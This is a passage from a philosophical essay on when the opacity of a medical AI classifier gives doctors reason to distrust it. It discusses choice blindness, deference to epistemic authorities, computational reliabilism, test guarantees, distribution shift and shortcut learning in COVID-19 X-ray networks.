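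Some choice-blindness research supports this. In follow-up studies, people who had defended the wrong photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In a study of political attitudes, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers, and many adopted the view that the feedback attributed to them. The change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view.

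Explanations of opaque models usually come from a second program, which has no influence on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while the explanation program cites age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer notices. A person who cited age would tend to give age weight in later decisions.

Peters adds that an expert's intuitions may have begun as explicit rules. A doctor learns rules in training, applies them until they become habits and eventually forgets them. Her snap judgments are then opaque even to her, but they derive from reasons that her profession has examined. A neural network's outputs derive instead from correlations that a learning procedure found in data. Peters concedes that people absorb stereotypes in the same way as sound rules, and claims only that human decisions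 are sometimes more transparent than a model's.

Mindshaping makes people more predictable but not more accurate. The participants who chose the switched face again were being consistent with a false story. A radiologist who invents a bad reason for a correct diagnosis and then follows it will make worse diagnoses. Peters infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people mostly act in line with the reasons they give. But complaints would also be rare if nobody noticed the inconsistency, and most people in the original experiments did not notice the switch. The benefit for a doctor deciding what to believe is indirect. Once a colleague has committed to a rule, others can check whether it is a good one.

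### The case for a double standard

Ross contrasts Zerilli and colleagues with Günther and Kasirzadeh, who think algorithms should be held to a higher standard. One reason to agree with Günther and Kasirzadeh is that engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, whereas nobody can redesign a pilot's brain. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, software repeatedly pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 Max. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high would be true in a sense, but it would not identify that fault. People who can find such faults, and who are responsible for the design, have a duty to look for them.

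This argument fits the aircraft better than the X-ray classifier. Programmers wrote the flight software's rules, so studying them could reveal the mistake. The classifier's engineers can examine its design just as freely, but examining its ten million weights does not show them what it has learned. The duty to look is also a moral one, and it bears on belief only if looking would probably reveal something. In that case, a developer who doesn't look leaves users with weaker evidence than they could have had.

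Zerilli and colleagues want explanations that resemble human reasons, and they borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which we predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks this often works, but he considers the stance legitimate only where it predicts well. Some of the features that a neural network computes are combinations of pixel values that people have no word for. If nobody can say what the network "believes" about an image, nobody can use its beliefs to predict what it will do with the next one. This objection is epistemic, because people can use the stance to anticipate one another's errors, however imperfectly, but could not use it to anticipate the network's.

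In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that models may be just as transparent as people but argues that they are opaque in a different way. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden workings are much alike and mostly familiar. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill uses Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. Nobody can see inside a human decision-maker either, but we know that no human would do that. In Hill's view, holding AI to a higher standard of transparency is not really a double standard, because we should be equally wary of humans if their minds were as varied and unfamiliar.

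Hill's point also applies to models that could do far less harm, such as an X-ray classifier. In an invented example, 1 in 100 radiologists who score 95% on an exam are right only 70% of the time in practice, as are 1 in 10 classifiers with the same score. The rest do as well in practice as on the test. A doctor should then expect an accuracy of about 94.8% from the radiologist and 92.5% from the classifier. She would distrust the classifier slightly and the radiologist hardly at all, without being biased. Real figures would depend on the kind of model. If many similar classifiers had done well in hospitals for years, most of the difference would disappear, even though they would be just as opaque.

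### Questions, familiar mistakes and blame

Defenders of human experts often mention that experts can answer questions. Their answers can be useful despite choice blindness, because a reason can be good evidence for a diagnosis even if it did not cause it. If a radiologist points to a shadow at the base of the left lung, a colleague can judge whether it indicates pneumonia, even if the radiologist found it only after making the diagnosis. Being able to answer is an epistemic advantage only if somebody examines the answer, and people do not always do so. Zerilli and colleagues cite a study in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", a reason with no content. Whether patients are entitled to an answer is a separate, moral question.

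Experts also see problems much as their colleagues do. This is an advantage because, as Hill notes, a colleague knows roughly which X-rays are hard and can be more careful with them. But people who see things alike also tend to make the same mistakes, so a classifier with unfamiliar weaknesses may catch an error that three radiologists would all have made.

Experts' accountability for their mistakes matters mainly for moral and legal reasons. An injured patient wants someone to take responsibility, and nobody can shame or fine a classifier. The epistemic argument is that the threat of punishment makes people more careful, and so more trustworthy. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such incentives only because other motives lead them astray, and a machine has no such motives. This reply holds for the classifier but not for the company selling it, which may profit from exaggerating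 its accuracy. Penalties for false claims would therefore give doctors some reason to believe the company's test results.

### Deferring to a better judge

Even if the classifier is more accurate than the radiologist who uses it, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Philosophers treat this as a question about *epistemic authorities*, sources that are much better placed than the person consulting them to find the truth in some field and can help that person find it. Lange argues that some AI systems qualify, at least if an authority need not have beliefs or intentions.

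According to *preemptionism*, a view associated with Linda Zagzebski, an authority's word should replace one's own reasons, not be added to them. The main argument for it appeals to track records. Suppose the radiologist is right about 85% of X-rays and the classifier about 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18.5% of the images, and the classifier will be right in 77% of those cases. If the radiologist always adopts the classifier's verdict, she will be right 95% of the time. If she keeps her own verdict in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy will fall to 90%.

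On the rival *total evidence view*, the authority's word is a weighty reason that one should combine with one's other reasons. The same figures also support this view. When the radiologist and the classifier agree, they are right 99% of the time, but when they disagree, the classifier is right only 77% of the time. A radiologist who disregarded her own opinion would be 95% confident in every case. She would also lose a good way of choosing which patients to send for another scan, which is to pick those on whom she and the classifier disagree. And if she can tell when she has relevant information that the classifier lacks, she can overrule it in those cases and be right more than 95% of the time.

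One argument in medical ethics is that people distrust black boxes because they fear preemption, in which a model's verdict replaces everything else they believe. A blood test gives doctors a result to interpret, but a diagnostic model gives them a finished diagnosis, and a busy clinic leaves little time to challenge it. People may feel that they are expected to defer completely, even in a matter of life and death. This violates epistemic autonomy, the ideal of thinking for oneself about what to believe. According to the argument, however, the distrust is unjustified because preemptionism, the view that people should defer in this way, is false, so nobody has to give up their own reasons.

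No study has shown that this fear drives people's distrust. Even if it does, the conclusion does not follow, because people may have other grounds for distrust. A doctor who treats the classifier's output as one piece of evidence must still decide how much weight to give it, and a suspicion of hidden faults is a reason to give it less. The argument works only against someone who rejects a model outright because she thinks she would otherwise have to obey it.

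Lange also rejects preemptionism but concludes that mistrust of AI is often warranted. Lange considers preemption riskier with AI than with human experts because users who see an impressive record are tempted to assume that the system's output already reflects whatever they know. A doctor who sets aside her own reasons also gets none from the system to replace them. Lange argues that the doctor should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable in its field, except in circumstances Lange lists, such as when she has relevant information that the output plausibly does not reflect.

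For this default to apply, Lange also requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Lange judges that few current systems meet these requirements, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation. A user who does not defer to a system with a poor record or secret training data is responding to evidence, not merely recoiling from new technology.

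Opacity makes the exception for unconsidered information especially hard to apply. Suppose the classifier labels an X-ray "pneumonia", and the radiologist notices scars from an old infection, which can resemble pneumonia. She could ask a colleague whether he had taken the scars into account, but she cannot ask the classifier. The scars are in the image it received, so its output may already reflect them, and she does not know whether it does. If she overrules it whenever she has such a doubt, she will lose some of the accuracy that made it worth deferring to, but if she never does, she is in practice letting its output replace her own reasons.

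## The argument that a reliable model need not be understood

Some philosophers, called computational reliabilists, think that if the classifier is right often enough, this radiologist is justified in believing its output, whether or not anyone can explain it. On their view, she need not worry about whether the output reflects the scars. Their position, which starts from a general theory of justified belief, is the fullest case against treating opacity as a reason for distrust.

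### Process reliabilism

Alvin Goldman proposed the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). As Durán and Formanek explain in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a belief is justified on this theory if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Many earlier philosophers had held that a justified belief needs reasons the believer could bring to mind.

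For example, a child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that a dog is there, though she knows nothing about retinas. Her visual system is opaque to her, but it is usually right about such things, which Goldman considers enough for justification. Wishful thinking usually leads to false beliefs, so the beliefs it produces are unjustified even when they happen to be true.

A reliable process may sometimes fail, and a single success does not make a process reliable. In an example from Goldman that Durán and Formanek quote, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

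Goldman also added a condition about defeaters, roughly that a belief from a reliable process is unjustified if the person had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led her to give the belief up. A radiologist who has been warned about corrupted images is therefore not justified in believing the classifier's outputs, however good the classifier is.

### From simulations to medicine

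Durán and Formanek use the theory to answer a sceptical argument about computer simulations. According to that argument, nobody is justified in believing a simulation's results, because justification requires checking every step that led to them and no human can do that. Durán and Formanek reject this requirement. They argue that a scientist is justified in believing a result if the simulation is a reliable process, even though nobody can check every step.

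Goldman requires only that a process be reliable, not that anyone show that it is. Durán and Formanek object that this leaves much of scientific practice unexplained, since scientists work hard to show that their simulations can be trusted. In their version of his view, anyone who claims that a simulation is reliable must give reasons, and those reasons must come from methods that are themselves reliable. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from randomly generated positions, and nobody should trust its results if the random-number generator is faulty.

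Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to think a model is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the real world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that recur in models built in different ways. In their example, two very different simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5–10% on how many people it would affect. The third is the past successes and failures of the techniques used, and the fourth is expert judgment, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

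Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the view to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

But Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief in an algorithm's output settles what to do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby, doctors who accept the output can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

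### Three kinds of reliability indicator

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". These are features of how people build, test and use an algorithm that count towards its reliability. None requires knowing the rule a model has learned.

*Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, how engineers collected the data, and whether they tried the model on data unlike its training set. The X-ray classifier's 95% accuracy on 2,000 new images is evidence of this type. Doing equally well at a second hospital would be further evidence, as would rejecting corrupted images instead of labelling them. Durán's cautionary example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism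 to prevent harm when the software failed.

*Scientific practice* concerns the connection between an algorithm and what experts know about its subject. For the classifier, much depends on how the labels were assigned. "Pneumonia" might mean that one hurried radiologist diagnosed it, that three radiologists agreed, or that a laboratory test later confirmed it. Experts can also notice that a model is reliable only in some settings. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgment. This shows that a good record in one country is weak evidence of reliability in another, though it does not prove that the system was wrong, since standards of treatment differ between countries.

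*Acceptance by critical communities*, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, comes from debate, replication and trials. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers using a system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists warned that it could weaken patients' defences against viruses, especially in people with poor immune systems. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their original finding. Durán thinks this debate helped establish the conditions under which people could rely on the system. The X-ray classifier would gain the same kind of support if independent hospitals repeated its test and radiologists debated its mistakes.

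Durán denies that good technical performance alone makes a model reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "criminal" photo above a random "non-criminal" one, was 0.954. (Durán treats this score as an accuracy of about 95%, which is not quite the same thing.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still considers the original network unreliable, because it has no connection to any accepted theory of crime or evidence about what causes crime.

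Durán is surely right not to believe the network's outputs, but reliabilism alone does not explain why. If the network classified new faces correctly 95% of the time, it would be reliable in Goldman's sense, however absurd the idea behind it. A reliabilist therefore has to argue that the network would be less accurate on other photos. Durán suspects this, and the lack of any plausible link between faces and crime is a good reason to suspect it. On this reading, a connection to accepted science is evidence of reliability and not a separate requirement.

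The X-ray classifier has an advantage because people understand how an image of the lungs could reveal pneumonia. This shows that a classifier could detect pneumonia from the lungs, but it doesn't establish that this one does.

### What follows about distrust

Computational reliabilism implies that opacity gives no epistemic reason for distrust when all three types of indicator are good. The classifier is right equally often whether or not anyone understands how it works. If a doctor accepts all the evidence that it is 95% accurate, she has no reason to expect lower accuracy merely because she cannot see inside it. She would have a reason if nobody had tested it on patients like hers, but that reason would count against a transparent model too.

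Durán and Jongsma qualify this position by proposing transparency as an additional indicator of reliability. If two models have equally good evidence of every other kind, the transparent one has slightly more in its favour. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary in the same journal, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed that Durán and Jongsma go further in one passage and call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. That contradicts Durán and Jongsma's main claim, because their argument works only if other evidence can make up for a lack of transparency.

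### Validation and explanation

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) contrasts two views of when doctors are justified in using opaque outputs to make decisions. On the *Validation View*, it is enough that the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the *Explanation View*, the doctor must also have a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and enables her to understand why the system gave it. The two views conflict over a model like the X-ray classifier if it is well validated but nobody can explain its outputs.

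Computational reliabilists have reason to favor the Validation View, although their theory concerns belief and Holm's question concerns use. Holm defends the Explanation View, mainly for decisions that doctors share with their patients. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the system is and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranked this treatment first. Holm argues that she therefore lacks information she needs for an informed choice. She may also have values that no accuracy figure reflects, and might, for instance, reject a treatment that would end an activity she loves.

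This argument gives no reason to think the ranking is wrong. Holm accepts that validation can give a doctor good reason to believe that a system gets things right, and that this alone may sometimes justify deferring to it. The need for an explanation comes from the ideal of shared decision-making. A patient who refuses surgery because nobody can explain the recommendation may be acting reasonably even if she does not distrust the system in the epistemic sense. The argument has less force for the X-ray classifier, because a patient does not decide whether she has pneumonia, though she does decide whether to take antibiotics.

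Holm comes closer to an argument about truth when discussing the doctor's responsibilities. Doctors have to combine an output with what else they know about the patient, and Holm thinks they must understand their evidence to do this well. An explanation might show that a recommendation depended on a family history the patient knows to be wrong. That would be a reason to doubt the recommendation itself, but Holm's argument does not depend on finding such errors.

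### Reliability and evidence of reliability

A long-standing objection to Goldman is that a reliable process does not justify a belief if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. The power leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. Many philosophers think he is irrational to believe this, even though the belief comes from a reliable process.

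Opaque models can put doctors in the same position. Suppose two hospitals install identical copies of the X-ray classifier. The first has checked the classifier's outputs for a year, while the second bought it because of a brochure. The copies are equally reliable, so by Goldman's basic formula the doctors at both hospitals are justified in believing the outputs, even though those at the second would have believed a worthless classifier just as readily.

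Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe the difference as one between external and internal justification. A belief has external justification if the process behind it is in fact reliable, and internal justification if the believer can give good reasons for thinking so. Because people can judge whether a process is reliable only from the evidence they have, Schmidt and Blatt argue that a theory meant to guide conduct must also require internal justification. Durán and Formanek already do this by requiring reasons for any claim of reliability.

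With this requirement, a doctor at the second hospital can rationally distrust an excellent model because she has no evidence that it is excellent. Opacity is not her reason for distrust, but it makes her situation worse. If the model were a short list of rules, she could read them and form some opinion of her own. Because it is opaque, she depends entirely on what others tell her about how they built and tested it.

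Most doctors could not assess that information by themselves. Schmidt and Blatt think doctors need certifiers, which are institutions that examine systems against recognised standards and that other experts monitor. A certifier would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main elements, the important design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism cannot avoid every demand for transparency. They are right, but the demand is modest. A construction model does not include the rule that the network learned, so the X-ray classifier could be certified even if its rule remained opaque to everyone.

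A sceptic can then ask what makes the certifier's methods reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable methods ends. But the same question arises for thermometers and blood tests, so it gives no special reason to doubt opaque models.

### Reliance by default

All this evidence might be unnecessary if people were entitled to rely on computers by default. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a person is entitled to accept what others tell her if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. A visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station need not investigate the stranger first. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms later drew on Burge's idea to explain how scientists can be warranted in relying on computer simulations. If the entitlement also covers the X-ray classifier, the doctors at the second hospital may believe its outputs until they have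 a stronger reason to doubt them.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reject the comparison with testimony. They argue that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, because scientific work has stricter norms than everyday conversation. Trust in pocket calculators also rests on evidence. Hardly anyone tests a calculator before using it, but people who rely on a new one are drawing on calculators' decades of correct answers, a record that a new kind of diagnostic network lacks.

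Durán's view fits better with Symons and Alvarado's, since reliability indicators would have little purpose if outputs deserved belief without them. It is therefore not a prejudice for the doctor to decline to rely on an untested model, even if she has found no fault in it. But once there is good evidence that the model is reliable, she needs a reason to set that evidence aside.

### The user's part in the process

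A classifier produces outputs, but a person must interpret an output to form a belief from it. Schmidt and Blatt think Durán and Formanek overlook this step. In Schmidt and Blatt's example, a police officer operates a rescue robot whose screen shows the label "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The same label can therefore be part of a reliable belief-forming process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

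Suppose the X-ray classifier marks a fifth of its outputs "low confidence". It is right on 80% of these and 98.75% of the rest, or 95% overall. A radiologist who believes every output will be right 95% of the time. If she believes only the unmarked outputs and orders another test for the other patients, the beliefs she bases on the classifier will be right almost 99% of the time. To do this, she needs to know what the mark means but not how the network works.

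Véliz and colleagues point out that users can also make the process worse through automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable automated advice is. They suggest that transparency might offer some protection, but consider it an open empirical question whether opaque systems make people more or less complacent.

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) accepts that the process includes the setting in which people design and use an algorithm, which allows for Schmidt and Blatt's correction. Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the harm an error would do. Humphreys goes further, arguing that a few grave errors can undermine an otherwise excellent record.

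### Reliable over what range of cases

Computational reliabilists also have to say which cases count when they measure reliability. Suppose 200 of the classifier's 2,000 test images came from portable scanners, and the classifier was right on 140 of these and on 1,760 of the other 1,800. Its accuracy is 95% overall, about 98% on ordinary scans and 70% on portable ones. If a doctor believes an output about a portable scan, her belief comes from a process that is 95% reliable if all scans count and 70% reliable if only portable scans do.

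The lower figure looks more relevant, but the description can be narrowed further, to portable scans of elderly men, or of elderly men with pacemakers. At the limit, it covers only this one image, on which a deterministic classifier is either always right or always wrong. An output would then be justified exactly when it was true, so no mistake could be justified. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in general.

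Stefan Buijsman argues that AI systems make the problem harder, because they are typically reliable over a limited range of inputs but not over the full range of possible inputs. He proposes measuring reliability only over cases where the content of the belief and the input are both similar to the actual ones. For the classifier, reliability would then be roughly how often a "pneumonia" output is right on images like the one the doctor is looking at.

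The 2026 version of Durán's *Beyond Transparency* defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", but gives no general method for fixing that range. In defending reliabilism, Durán does say what to do when conditions change. If a face-recognition system is reliable for uncovered faces but fails when people start wearing masks, its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or engineers adapt the system. Similarly, people stop relying on their eyes in fog without concluding that they have bad eyesight.

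This advice works well for masks and fog, which anyone can see. It is harder to follow when nobody knows which changes affect the model. Two X-rays may look alike to a radiologist but differ in a pixel pattern that affects the network's output. Engineers can measure accuracy separately for every group of patients they think of, but without knowing what the network responds to, they cannot be sure they have thought of the right groups. Opacity can therefore leave a doctor unsure which accuracy figure applies to her patient, even if every figure she has is correct.

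Véliz and colleagues describe a case in which the range shifts over time. A model judges the severity of cancers in patients, some of whom live near a toxic factory. When a scan from that area is unclear, the model rightly diagnoses a serious cancer. Five years later, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model's diagnoses do not change. Patients then have needless operations, and the mistake is hard to spot because nobody can observe how a removed tumour would have developed. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, not the indicators that Durán and Jongsma list.

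Durán can reply that the later version of the theory counts clinical trials among its indicators and treats every judgment of reliability as provisional. But a trial takes time, and somebody needs a reason to start one. If the doctors had known that the model used patients' addresses, they would have had that reason as soon as they heard that the factory had closed.

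## What test results leave open about an opaque model

Véliz and colleagues describe a cancer model that made sound diagnoses until a factory closed. Test results show how a model performs under the conditions in which it was tested. Under those conditions, they support a mathematical guarantee that applies to opaque and transparent models alike. Once the conditions change, the guarantee no longer holds, and what the model has learned starts to matter.

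### What a test guarantees

Suppose a hospital tests the X-ray classifier on n images, each drawn independently and at random from the patients on whom doctors will use it. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any probability d, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than √(ln(2/d) / (2n)) is at most d. With d = 0.05, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and about 3 points for the 2,000 images of the running example. The standard error gave a narrower margin of about one point for the same 2,000-image test, but it relies on an approximation, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any level of accuracy.

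The formula doesn't refer to how the model works, so the margin is the same for a one-line rule as for a network with ten million weights. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, presents guarantees of this kind as machine learning's own theory of reliability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that, on this approach, only inductive evidence counts towards reliability, and opacity is epistemically irrelevant.

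However, Grote and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires engineers not to use the test images to choose the model. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the classifier, tests all of them on the same 10,000 images and sells the one with the best score. That score is probably due partly to luck. To cover all 20 versions at once, the company has to replace d with d/20 in the formula, which widens the margin from 1.4 points to 1.8. This correction is not enough if the engineers keep adjusting the network in response to test scores.

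As Grote and colleagues explain, statistical learning theory can show that training accuracy will carry over to new cases, but only if engineers search a limited family of functions, and the families used with deep neural networks are usually too rich for the theory to give a useful result. The case for trusting a network's accuracy therefore rests almost entirely on tests with new data.

### When the population changes

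The most demanding condition is that the test images come from the population on which doctors will use the model. Distribution shift violates this condition, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley 2025) describes several ordinary causes. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the neighbourhood and bring different diseases. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask their doctors about it. Grote and colleagues add that a model can change its own population, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to end a lockdown.

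Transparent models lose the guarantee in the same way. Opacity also makes little difference if a shift affects only recorded features. In an earlier example, the classifier was right on about 98% of ordinary scans and 70% of portable ones, and a tenth of the scans were portable. At a hospital where four scans in ten are portable, its accuracy should be about 87%, provided that its accuracy on each kind of scan stays the same. Anyone with the test results can work this out without knowing how the classifier reads an image. The calculation is impossible if nobody recorded the feature that changes.

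### Two explanations of one score

Suppose the classifier was trained on images from a hospital that scans most of its pneumonia patients on a machine that prints a distinctive letter in the corner of the image. A doctor at another hospital, where no machine prints this letter, considers two hypotheses. One is that the classifier responds to signs of disease in the lungs and is 95% accurate at both hospitals. The other is that it relies on the letter and is 95% accurate at the training hospital but only 60% accurate at the doctor's. In that case, the letter would be a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection to it.

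If she gives the shortcut hypothesis a probability of 30%, she should expect an accuracy of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%, at her own hospital. She accepts the test score and has made no mistake about it, but she distrusts the classifier because she expects it to be less accurate at her hospital than it was on the test.

More tests at the first hospital cannot help her decide between the two hypotheses, because both predict 95% accuracy there. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. After a million more images from there, Hoeffding's margin would be down to 0.14 points, but the probability of a shortcut would still be 30%.

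A small test at the second hospital would do much better. If the doctor collects 20 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, she should expect the classifier to get about 19 right if it relies on signs of the disease and about 12 if it relies on the letter. A score of 19 would be nearly 800 times as likely if it relies on signs of the disease, and would cut the probability of a shortcut from 30% to less than one in a thousand. In practice, the classifier might rely on the letter only partly, and 20 images cannot distinguish an accuracy of 95% from one of 88%.

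Looking inside the model could also help. Suppose an inspection detects the shortcut 80% of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut falls to about 8%, and the expected accuracy at the second hospital rises to about 92%. It is a separate question whether any current inspection method is that reliable.

Opacity therefore matters when the available tests cannot tell apart hypotheses that predict different behavior from the model in use. A hospital that can easily test the classifier on its own patients loses little by not seeing inside it. Its doctors can keep relying on the classifier even if it does use the letter, at least until someone replaces the machine. A new clinic with no confirmed diagnoses of its own loses much more, because inspection might be the only way to learn which hypothesis is true before patients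 depend on the answer.

The doctor's distrust is reasonable only to the extent that models like this one have turned out to use shortcuts. If the probability of a shortcut were 1% rather than 30%, the expected accuracy at the second hospital would be 94.65%, barely below the test score.

### The COVID-19 networks

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

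The researchers built their first dataset in the usual way. All 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites, and all 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital, the clinical center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore also separated positive cases from negative ones. The researchers expected this to be less of a problem in their second dataset, because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the same region of Spain, though from two separate collections made at different times.

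DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on unseen images from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. They report that the networks' AUC, which measures how well they rank positive images above negative ones, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76. Guessing would score 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Training on the supposedly safer dataset did not prevent this. The first tests did not reveal the weakness because their images came from the same two sources as the training images.

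To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers edited X-rays. Technicians mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter, and the style of the letter differed between the sources. When the researchers gave a negative image the marker from a positive one, the network's estimated odds that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Replacing random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimated odds, because patients in the positive images were usually positioned that way.

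These edits were made to only a few chosen images, so they do not measure how much the networks relied on each feature overall. But together with the drop in AUC, they are strong evidence that the networks used shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the drop arose because the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients might have had normal-looking lungs. AUC still dropped when they counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

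Simpler models did not avoid the shortcuts either, because the fault lay in the data. One of them was a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted features. Its features came from a large network, so this model was also opaque. Opacity allowed the shortcuts to go unnoticed while the test scores looked excellent, but it did not create them.

The study also suggests that testing at a second hospital can miss some shortcuts. At new hospitals as well as familiar ones, networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the second. DeGrave and colleagues did not show that their networks used sex in this way, only that they could have. Still, a good result at the second hospital is mainly evidence about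 that hospital. It rules out shortcuts that fail there, but not ones that would fail at a third. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that even a reliable model of this kind would not give its users knowledge, because its outputs could too easily have been wrong.

### Same training, different models

The COVID-19 datasets were close to the worst possible, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a problem that can remain even with good data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Some of these models may rely on the right features and others on shortcuts, and accuracy on such test data gives no basis for choosing between them.

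D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where a model needs a shortcut to get the best score on its data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. If a doctor's suspicion drew on information missing from the photograph, a network can reach the highest possible score only by using the ink, so every well-trained network will tend to have this fault. When the problem is underspecification, a network that uses only signs of the disease might score just as well, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

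To detect underspecification, the researchers trained the same network repeatedly and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting weights. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of a standard network for recognising objects in photographs. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

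The medical results are similar but less dramatic. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave about equally accurate probabilities for each familiar camera type but clearly different probabilities for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, much of the variation between skin types could have been due to chance.

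Underspecification offers one way to interpret the doctor's 30%. Suppose the company trains the X-ray classifier ten times, and all ten copies score 95% at the first hospital but three fail at other hospitals. A doctor who does not know which copy they have should assign a 30% probability to having one of those three. The company can run this check without understanding how any of the copies work. However, the check could miss a problem if all ten copies rely on the same shortcut and agree everywhere the company tests them.

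The finding also weakens one kind of evidence that computational reliabilists accept, a technique's past success. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test, which probes a model with specially chosen inputs, gives evidence about the individual trained model and not about the method that produced it. If a company retrains its classifier with the same method and data, the earlier version's good record in other hospitals is only indirect evidence about the new one, even when both have the same test score.

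### How often to expect a shortcut

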